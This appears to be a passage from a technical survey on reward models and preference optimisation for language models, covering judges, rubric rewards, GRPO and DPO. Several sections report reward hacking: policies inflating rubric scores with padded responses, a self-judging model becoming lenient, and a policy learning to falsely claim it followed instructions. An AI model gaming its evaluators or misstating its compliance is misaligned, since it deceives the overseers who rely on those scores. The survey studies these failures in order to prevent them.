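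Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used this approach on pairs of short stories. The accuracy of a judge with 4 billion parameters rose from 60.0% to 83.2%, but only to 64.7% when it imitated a larger model's reasoning instead. Another model supplied the labels, so they were probably more predictable than human labels.

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on human labels about privacy. They focused on AI agents that read a user's emails and calendar before writing a message. Such an agent can reveal something private or leave out something the recipient needs. For the labels, 599 people provided 3,516 annotations of 1,350 pairs of messages. They marked leaks and omissions, chose the better message and explained why.

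The judge had to mark whether each message leaked private information and give a preference from −2 to +2. The researchers converted each person's vote to the same scale, with ±2 for a clear preference, ±1 for a slight one and 0 for a tie, and used the average as the target. If three people voted +2, +1 and 0, the target was +1, and a judgement of +1 earned more than one of −1. Averaging keeps some of the information about disagreement that a majority vote discards. Each pair appeared in both orders, so the judge couldn't earn rewards by favouring a position.

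Training raised three judges' accuracy at predicting the majority's verdict (first message, second message or tie) from 43–52% to 77–83%. Tamber and colleagues then trained policies with these judges and, for comparison, with an untrained judge that read people's annotations of two other messages for the same task. The table shows how many of each policy's messages neither leaked private information nor left out anything important.

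| Policy | Before training | Trained judge | Untrained judge with human annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The trained judges' policies leaked less but omitted more. With Nemotron, leaks fell from 56% of messages to 28%, while omissions rose from 53% to 62%. The researchers had left omissions out of the judge's training because people marked too few of them, so a policy could score well by withholding information. The untrained judge could read about omissions in the human annotations, but it needs annotations for every training prompt, and without them it made the policy worse. The models that measured these results also read human annotations, which may have favoured the untrained judge.

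Another way to reduce the need for human labels is to train a judge on its own most consistent verdicts. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced human labels with a combination of the judge's current verdicts on a pair and its labels from earlier rounds. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained this way averaged 72.2 across five tests, compared with 72.5 for training on human labels and 70.9 before training. Adding a small bonus for critiques that resembled one another raised the score to 73.5. The method works when the judge starts out mostly right, but if the judge consistently prefers padded emails, training will reinforce that preference.

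### When the policy is its own judge

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models for tasks that have no automatic check. Instead, it collected prompts with rubrics and had the policy grade the responses it wrote. Reinforcement learning trained the policy both to write and to grade. DeepSeek argues that grading can then draw on all of the policy's reasoning ability, and that the method needed "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

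In describing the method, DeepSeek doesn't report the number of annotations, the judge's accuracy or a comparison with a separate reward model. V4's benchmark scores reflect its whole training process, so they can't show how much the judge contributed.

When the same model writes and judges responses, an update meant to improve the responses can also change the judge. The reward can then rise because the responses got better or because the judge became more lenient. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Cohere observed the judge becoming more lenient, which they call "always-yes collapse". Their model wrote a response, then answered yes or no to each item on a checklist of the prompt's requirements. The reward was the share of items marked yes. By step 400 of training, the reward had risen, but the model's score on a test of following instructions had fallen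 from 73.9% to 55.1%.

They reduced the problem by continuing to train the model on checklist items with known answers and penalising it for approving too many items. Training DeepSeek's model to judge might have a similar effect if enough of that training relies on outside labels. Tamber and colleagues used a simpler method, freezing a copy of the initial policy to serve as the judge while the policy trained. The judge therefore couldn't become more lenient, but it also couldn't get better as the policy improved.

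### Turning verdicts into rewards

A judge that is good at comparing responses doesn't necessarily provide a good reward. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained scalar and generative reward models on HelpSteer3-Preference, starting from the same language model. The generative model, which unlike the scalar model also learned from the labellers' written reasons, was much better at picking the better of two responses. But most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers used the two models to train policies. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the policies scored 31.4 and 30.5 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses.

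The researchers blame the way they turned verdicts into numbers. The judge compared each new response with a reference response, and the reward was the probability it assigned to the new response's letter. But after a judge has written several paragraphs in favour of email B, its probability of answering "B" is close to 1. Three emails that beat the reference might get 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99, even if one is excellent and the others are barely better than the reference. The remaining differences reflect the judge's confidence more than the quality of the emails. Training methods that divide rewards by their spread within a group can magnify this noise.

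The remedy uses only the verdicts. In one version, the judge compares a policy's responses with each other, and each response's reward is proportional to its number of wins. For example, if email A beats B, C and D, and B beats only C and D, then A gets 3 points and B gets 2. When the verdicts form a cycle, a program drops the verdicts with the least support from repeated judgements.

The second version compares each response with a fixed set of "anchor" responses from an earlier model and counts how many it beats. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 judgements, but comparing each with four anchors takes 64. Anchors also provide a stable standard. If responses are compared only with each other, a mediocre email can win often when the rest of its group is poor. The table gives results for 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before it responds.

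| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Probability of the verdict | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Wins against other responses | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

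Language models grade the first three tests, so a policy trained by a judge might do well on them by learning a style that judges rate highly. MATH-500 has known answers, and the improvement over the scalar model there was also about six points, so the gains are less likely to be only a matter of style.

*Each Prompt Matters* (2025), from Shopee's language-model team, found scalar scores unreliable in training for responses near the average of their group, where a small error can turn a reward into a penalty. The team replaced the scores with a judge that marks each response as better than, similar to or worse than a reference answer.

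### Cost, size and inspection

Writing an assessment takes time. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites one comparison in which a scalar model processed 1,000 samples in 18.7 seconds and a generative model took 92.5. In another, the generative model wrote about 900 tokens per judgement, while the other model needed one. At that length, judging 16 responses against four anchors would take about 58,000 tokens for a single prompt, or twice that if each pair is judged in both orders, while a scalar model would calculate 16 numbers. As a compromise, the survey suggests scoring everything with a scalar model and using the generative model only for uncertain or important cases.

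The extra computation doesn't always improve results much. *SHE* (2025) compared scalar and generative reward models in training a system that rates the relevance of shopping search results. The system's accuracy score rose from 77.04 to 77.31 with the scalar model and to 77.66 with the generative one.

Both kinds of reward model improve with size. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues moved from 3-billion to 8-billion-parameter reward models, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 2.7 points with scalar scores and 3.6 with anchors. *RewardDance* found that generators produced better images as their reward model grew from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters. Larger judges also trained better story-writing models in experiments by Raychev and colleagues, although judges that reasoned first usually trained worse ones than judges that gave only a verdict.

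Generative reward models are easier to inspect than scalar ones. If a scalar model gives a complete email a low score, the developer has only the number. A generative model's written assessment might show that it missed the date or misread the instructions, and the developer can correct the instructions without retraining the model. The assessment is useful for this only if it reflects how the model reached its verdict.

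### Written reasons and real reasons

A judge writes its reasons before its verdict, so the reasons can affect the verdict. But as the French Revolution example showed, it can still reach the right verdict with flawed reasons.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two sets of advertisements for a game called Tips, limited to 100 characters each. Human experts preferred the second set, mainly because the first never named the game and broke the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose the second set. The stronger model, o3, checked the lengths and identified the missing name, and its reasons matched three of the experts' four. The reasons o3-mini gave matched none. They included the second set's emojis and its heading, which claimed that the ads were under 100 characters, a claim o3-mini didn't check. Across the whole test, even the best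 models found only about 40% of the reasons people gave.

The researchers then trained judges with a reward that multiplied the verdict's score, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched people's. A right verdict with none of the human reasons therefore earned nothing. The resulting judge scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, two tests of reward models, which was 3 and 7 points higher than a judge trained on verdicts alone.

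But a judge may have good reasons that no labeller thought of. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) score reasons without comparing them to a human's. Their method checks whether the claims are true, whether they cover the important differences and whether they support the verdict. It multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so one serious failure counts heavily. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, where an ordinary average would give 0.63. Training on these scores as well as verdicts raised an 8-billion-parameter judge from 73.5% to 76.2% on RM-Bench. It also made judges less sensitive to order, although the researchers hadn't trained them for that.

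Both methods test whether the judge's stated reasons are good, but not whether they led to its decision. The emojis may have determined o3-mini's choice, in which case its explanation gave a poor reason but the real one. Another judge could choose an email for its formatting, then justify the choice by correctly pointing out the missing date.

An experiment can detect some of these cases by changing something that shouldn't matter. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave judges pairs of summaries, one from a language model and one from an older program that extracts sentences. They showed the same pairs with no labels, correct labels, swapped labels or an impressive but meaningless badge. Because the summaries stayed the same, any consistent change had to come from the labels. Both verdicts and explanations shifted substantially towards the labels. The researchers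 also measured how far the explanation changed to suit the label when the verdict stayed the same.

Requiring the judge to record its evidence before scoring reduced the effect. The judge wrote notes on each summary, with quotations from the source, and couldn't edit them afterwards. It then scored the summaries using only those notes and ranked them by score. This makes it harder for the judge to invent reasons for a verdict it has already reached, but a label can still influence which evidence it records.

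## Expert-written rubrics as rewards

A judge with no guidance on a prompt has to decide both what a good response needs and whether the given response has it. An expert can make the first decision in advance by writing a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement.

### From criteria to a score

Suppose a housing lawyer writes this rubric for the email to the landlord:

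| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Gives the date the boiler broke | 5 |
| Asks for a repair by a specific day | 3 |
| Is polite | 2 |
| Contains an empty threat (unwanted) | 4 |

A judge marks each feature as present or absent, and a program combines the marks. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

reward = (weights of wanted features present + weights of unwanted features absent) / total weight

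An email that gives the date, is polite and makes no threat, but sets no deadline, gets a reward of (5 + 2 + 4)/(5 + 3 + 2 + 4) = 11/14, or about 0.79. Adding an empty threat lowers the reward to 7/14, or 0.50.

Some developers give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall mark, instead of calculating it from marks on each criterion. This lets the judge weigh the criteria itself but makes the mark harder to explain.

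### 48,562 criteria from physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on 5,000 conversations about health. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote its rubrics, which contain 48,562 unique criteria, or about ten per conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and instruction following. One subset uses 34 standard criteria, validated by several physicians, for critical behaviour such as referring emergencies.

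HealthBench penalizes flaws more heavily than the formula above. It subtracts the points for each flaw and divides by only the total points for wanted features. The email would score 7/10 without the threat and 3/10 with it. A blank email would score 0, whereas the other formula would give it 4/14 because it contains no threat.

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubricon* that the physician-written responses in HealthBench don't score well under the dataset's own rubrics. A rubric may list more than a physician would normally put in a reply.

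### Training on rubrics

HealthBench was built for testing, but *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics for training. Few human-written rubrics existed, so GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

An expert-written rubric can contain knowledge that the judge lacks. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky, so the rubric requires a recommendation of about 150 units, and the judge only has to check for that figure.

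A 7-billion-parameter policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. The best version, which used one overall mark, scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench than a policy trained on marks out of 10 that a judge gave without a rubric. Its relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, was up to 7%. A fixed list of general criteria did worse because it missed what each prompt needed.

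In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, so they could compare physicians' rubrics with generated ones:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Mark out of 10 | 23.9% |
| Mark out of 10, judge has a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
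| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the gain came from the reference answer. A judge given a reference answer but no rubric did almost as well as a judge given a rubric written without a reference answer. Removing the pitfall criteria from the generated rubrics did not change the score, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

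In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench responses. The GPQA-Diamond result is more reliable evidence because it was scored against known answers.

### Rubrics from people and from models

A direct test of rubric quality was much less favourable to models. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of responses that are hard to judge, often because the worse one is longer or better formatted. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. The table shows how often judges picked the response that people preferred:

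| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they produced matched no human one. Sampling more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini was right 48.0% of the time with four generated rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two human criteria.

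Model-written rubrics often missed criteria about whether a request could be answered. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so the judge rewarded a response that assumed 3% and rejected one that asked for the rate.

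Human-written rubrics didn't remove every error. In one case, the judge noted that a response lacked the complete replacement code the rubric required, then chose it anyway for its better explanation.

The gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts, since Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that mislead judges. But Tkachenko and colleagues found only moderate agreement on less selective data. They ranked responses from eight models using both generated and expert rubrics. The rankings from their best method had an average correlation of 0.43 with those from expert rubrics, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that generated rubrics for HealthBench captured some general aims but missed fine-grained clinical criteria.

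These results are compatible with the training experiment, in which generated rubrics matched physicians' rubrics. The model that generated those rubrics had a reference answer, which supplied much of the expertise. A rough rubric may also be good enough to improve a weak policy, even if it can't rank strong responses correctly.

### How a policy exploits its judge

GPT-4o-mini was also the weak judge in Scale AI's 2026 study of rubric exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science prompts with model-written rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but was not used in training. On medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority 83% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92% of the time.

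Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They then calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly marked criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2 as met, and the panel rejected only the first, the share would be 50%.

| Training judge | Medical criteria | Science criteria |
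|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. HealthBench scores rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, they reached 0.316. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way.

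The panel can be wrong too. Its members had F1 scores between 79 and 81 when compared with the labels of medical and science experts. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 and GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, about 75, so the weak judge wasn't far behind on ordinary responses. The gap mattered in training because training favoured responses that the weak judge wrongly credited.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error. The examples here apply them to the landlord email:

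- Partial credit (36%). The criterion requires the date the boiler broke and a deadline for the repair, and the judge accepts an email with only the date.
- Filling in what is missing (35%). The criterion requires the email to state that the tenant has no hot water. The email mentions only a broken boiler, and the judge infers the rest.
- Loose matching (29%). The criterion requires the landlord's legal duty to repair heating, and the judge accepts a general remark about tenants' rights.

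The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. A better judge therefore reduces all three kinds of error without eliminating any of them.

### A warning sign without an outside judge

Checking every criterion with three frontier models is expensive. The researchers therefore devised a measure, the self-internalisation gap, that needs only the policy and the rubrics:

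1. Add the rubric to the prompt and have the policy write ten responses.
2. Calculate the average log probability per token that the policy assigns to those responses.
3. Remove the rubric from the prompt and calculate the average again for the same responses.
4. Subtract the first average from the second, then average the result over 300 prompts.

Suppose the averages are −0.8 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, a gap of −0.4. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.9 and leaves the other unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.1. The policy has become more likely to write, without the rubric, what it would write with it.

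This works because even the original model could follow a rubric when it had one. The panel scored its responses to medical prompts at 0.75 with the rubric in view and 0.25 without it. The gap tracked the panel's score throughout training, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped improving midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, although the training reward was still rising. A developer could use that plateau as a signal to stop training.

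The gap measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't be used to detect faults in the rubric itself. Under the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, but the final policy had a different problem.

### What the rubric leaves out

When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of medical prompts. When the same three models compared the responses without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated both models from 1 to 7:

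| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. It is much harder for an expert to list every way an answer could mislead someone than to list the facts it needs.

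Part of the reversal may have come about because the researchers told the judges without rubrics to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. The researchers also ran the training only once for each setup, and the link between the rubrics' balance and the longer responses is a correlation.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal across several training runs. A 4-billion-parameter policy's score under HealthBench's conversation-specific rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the policy wrote 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which required the response not to bury the referral in verbose text.

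The paper attributes the harm to the weighted sum, because a policy that misses the most important decision can make up the points with easy additions. In a test before training, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. In creative and other writing tasks, however, judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained policy.

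### Changing how criteria combine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* addresses this problem by grouping related criteria and giving credit only when a response meets every criterion in a group. Suppose the email rubric has one group for the request (the date and the deadline, total weight 8) and another for tone (politeness and no empty threat, total weight 6). The email with no deadline earns nothing for the request, so its reward falls from 0.79 to 6/14, or 0.43. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the response does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care.

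Training with this method raised the consensus score from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the original model's 54.1, without lowering scores under the conversation-specific rubrics. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the drop in the consensus score, whereas making responses 42% shorter recovered almost none. The way criteria combine therefore explains only part of the drop.

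*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) also found that some qualities decline while the total score rises. Its method makes responses compete on each quality separately, which keeps a few qualities from dominating the reward.

An overall judgement can also cover what a list of criteria misses. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined a rubric score, a judge's overall mark and automatic checks of requirements such as length. If the email scores 0.79 on the rubric, 0.6 overall and 1 on the checks, equal weights give a reward of 0.80. Training with this combined reward raised the average scores of four policies across five tests by 4.7 to 8.7 points.

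### Criteria for flaws

Developers can also add the missing penalties. Tkachenko and colleagues have a model write a deliberately poor response that the current rubric may fail to catch. A second model call, made without the rubric, lists the response's defects, and a third turns them into new criteria. In the first round of improvements, this step raised agreement with expert rankings more than any other step did, from 0.362 to 0.388. The researchers then remove criteria that weaker models meet noticeably more often than stronger ones. They still recommend that experts review every generated rubric, which takes far less time than writing one from scratch.

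*RubricArmor* (2026) likewise repairs rubrics through adversarial testing before training begins, but a policy can develop new exploits during training. Chen and colleagues describe how DR Tulu, a system for training research agents, adds negative criteria as these exploits appear. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the rubric using the policy's own responses and gives credit both for including a claim and for supporting it.

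*Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the rubric unchanged but scores only a random selection of its criteria at each step. One step might check the email's date and tone, and another its deadline. This makes it harder for the policy to tailor its responses to one fixed list, and it requires no extra criteria or judge calls. However, the method can't penalise a flaw that the full rubric doesn't mention.

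### Judges that gather evidence

Some judging errors occur because the judge only reads the response. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a prompt required the letter p at least 15 times. One response had 16 and the other had 13. A judge that only read the responses chose the one with 13 in all three repeats, in both presentation orders. Liu and Wang's judge wrote a short program to count the letters and chose the one with 16 every time.

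A policy can exploit a judge that doesn't check its claims. When Liu and Wang trained a policy against the judge that could only read responses, the policy learned to state that it had followed the instructions. On an instruction-following test, 56 of its 541 responses contained an explicit claim of compliance, compared with one from the original model. Its average score on that test fell from 77.0 to 73.8, though it did better on a general chat test. Training with the judge that could run programs raised the instruction-following score, and at most two responses contained such a claim.

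The scoring rule also differed, which may explain part of the improvement. Liu and Wang separate mandatory rules from qualities that the judge scores out of 100, and meeting one more rule always raises the total more than any improvement in quality. For example, if the date and deadline are mandatory, an email that includes both and gets 10 points for politeness scores 2 + 10/101 = 2.10, while an email that includes only the date and gets 100 points for politeness scores 1 + 100/101 = 1.99.

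When Liu and Wang trained their rubric generator to help a judge pick preferred responses, the judge's average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but the generated rubrics became less similar to those written by experts. For instruction-following prompts, their F1 score against expert criteria fell from 46.3 to 38.1, as general qualities such as accuracy replaced explicit requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish.

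## How the score changes the model

Scalar reward models, judges and rubrics all produce a numerical score, which developers can use in the same few ways. Most of these methods share one objective, which balances a high score against a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### Reward minus distance

For each prompt, training looks for the policy that maximises:

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

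The average covers the policy's own responses. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over those responses, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets the penalty for each nat.

The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model. With no reward term, the best policy would be the starting model itself, including its faults. If the reward were the only term, the best policy would always write the highest-scoring response, even if it resembled nothing a labeller had judged. Lambert's RLHF Book explains that the penalty is needed because the reward is at best a proxy for what people want. Staying close to the starting model also protects variety and skills that the reward doesn't measure.

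The objective has an exact solution. Multiply each response's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two emails to the landlord score 1.2 and 0.4, and the starting model writes each of them half the time:

| β | Best policy's probability of the first email | Distance from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.07 nats |
| 0.4 | 88% | 0.33 nats |
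| 0.1 | 99.97% | 0.69 nats |

At β = 1, the policy writes the first email as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts labellers would choose it. At β = 0.1, it almost never writes the second email, though 31% of labellers would prefer it.

Developers disagree about how large a penalty they need. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, set it to zero for most of the reinforcement learning on an NVIDIA model, but to 0.03 when the reward came from a preference judge, to protect the model's other abilities. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) used no penalty and raised a score on software engineering tasks from 86.9% to 92.1%. It makes sense to use the penalty mainly with reward models, because they become less reliable on text unlike their training data, while a unit test gives the same result however far the policy has moved.

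### Best-of-n and rejection sampling

The simplest method, best-of-n sampling, does not change the model. The model writes n responses, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. With n = 16, there is an 81% chance that at least one response is among the best 10% of those the model would produce, but only a 15% chance that one is among the best 1%.

This method can't move far from the starting model, because choosing among 16 samples makes no response more than 16 times as probable as before. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL divergence is at most:

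ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the limit is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats. The true divergence can be lower. If the model always writes the same email, all 16 copies are identical and the divergence is zero. Doubling n to 32 doubles the computation but raises the limit by only 0.66 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same limit and shows that best-of-n raises the reward model's average score, which may not match what people think.

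Choosing the best of 16 responses while the model is in use requires generating all 16 for every prompt. Rejection sampling instead generates the extra responses once, to create training data. Developers collect the highest-scoring responses and train the model to imitate them with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They can also select the best responses from another model. For its chat examples, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) sampled several responses to each prompt from GLM-5, a Chinese open model, and kept the one that NVIDIA's judge rated highest.

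Imitating winners is stable and easy to run, but the model learns nothing from the losers. If all 16 emails leave out the date, the model learns to leave it out too. The method can also harm a strong model. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports that a model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 94.0% to between 87% and 88% after several kinds of imitation training, including rejection sampling.

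### Policy gradients: PPO and GRPO

Policy-gradient methods also train on low-scoring responses. The policy writes responses, and training raises the probability of every token in those that score better than expected and lowers it in those that score worse. The size of each change depends on the advantage, which is the reward minus the reward the policy would normally get.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, uses a value function to estimate the expected reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) instead samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward, as *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) explains.

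Suppose four emails receive rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean reward is 1, so the differences from the mean are 1, 0, 0 and −1. GRPO usually divides these by the rewards' standard deviation, here 0.71, which gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. (Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which gives ±1.22.) If the policy could write only these four emails and wrote each 25% of the time, one moderate update would change the probabilities to about 35%, 24%, 24% and 17%.

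Subtracting the group's mean also removes the arbitrary constant that Bradley-Terry scores can carry, which can differ for each prompt. If the reward model adds 5 to the score of every poem and nothing to the score of any email, the 5 disappears from the advantages.

Dividing by the standard deviation is more debatable, because it removes information about the size of the gap between scores. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon, that when one response in a group of 16 beats the rest, it gets an advantage of 3.75 whether it won by a full point or by 0.1. A gap of 0.1 might be just a grading error. When they trained a search agent with and without the division, the version without it did better on unseen questions at every matched check.

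PPO often makes several updates from one batch, and after the first update the policy differs from the one that generated the responses. The algorithm corrects for this with the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and stops rewarding changes beyond a limit. If the limit is 1.2 and a token in a good response started at 10%, the algorithm stops rewarding increases in its probability once it passes 12%. Yang and colleagues avoided this mismatch by making only one update per batch before sampling again.

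According to *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026), GRPO is now the most common of these algorithms because it balances performance against the computation it requires. It needs several responses to each prompt, and their rewards must differ.

### DPO: training on the pairs themselves

Direct preference optimisation reaches the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling. It follows from the exact solution above:

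1. Start with the best policy for a given reward. For each response, its probability is (starting probability × e^(reward/β)) / Z. Z is the total over all possible responses to the prompt, and nobody can calculate it because there are far too many.
2. Rearrange this to find the reward: reward = β ln(policy probability / starting probability) + β ln Z.
3. Subtract the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's. Both answer the same prompt, so they have the same Z, and it cancels.
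4. Put that gap into the standard reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [ln(policy/start) for the chosen response − ln(policy/start) for the rejected response])

Every quantity in the last line is a probability that a program can compute with the policy or a frozen copy of the starting model. Training the policy on this loss therefore replaces both the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

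Suppose β = 0.1, and training has made the chosen email 20 times as probable as it was at the start and the rejected one 1/150 as probable. The natural logarithms of these ratios are about 3 and −5, so the gap is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 and the loss is 0.37, the same as for a reward model that scores the emails 1.2 and 0.4. Logarithms of −2 and −10 would give the same loss, but both emails would have become less probable, and the probability they lost would have gone to other responses.

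The derivation assumes that preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and that training finds the best policy. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that when these assumptions don't hold, a lower loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward.

| Method | When the model writes responses | What else it needs | Where it fits |
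|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | At every use | A scorer | Spare computing, no retraining |
| Rejection sampling | Before each round of training | A scorer | Building fine-tuning data |
| PPO | Throughout training | A scorer and a value function | One response per prompt |
| GRPO | Throughout training | A scorer and several responses per prompt | Large runs with cheap scoring |
| DPO | Not at all, if pairs already exist | A frozen starting model | Stored pairs, or tasks that are slow to run |

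### Fresh responses or stored ones

Ordinary DPO is offline, meaning the training data stay fixed while the policy changes, whereas online methods train on the policy's current outputs. Lanchantin and colleagues ran DPO both offline and online to separate the effect of this difference from the effect of the choice of loss, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An automatic check marked the answers to mathematics problems, and each DPO pair contained a right answer and a wrong one.

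| Training | Model that writes the responses | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% |
| DPO, offline | The starting model | 53.7% |
| DPO | A copy refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9% |
| DPO | A copy refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% |
| DPO, online | The current policy | 58.7% |
| GRPO | The current policy | 58.1% |

Changing the loss function made almost no difference, but using fresh responses added about five points. Slightly older responses also worked, so a recent copy of the policy can generate responses while the policy itself trains. On ordinary chat requests scored by a reward model, offline DPO again did much worse. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) found the same gap after carefully tuning offline DPO and giving the offline and online versions identical settings and the same number of updates.

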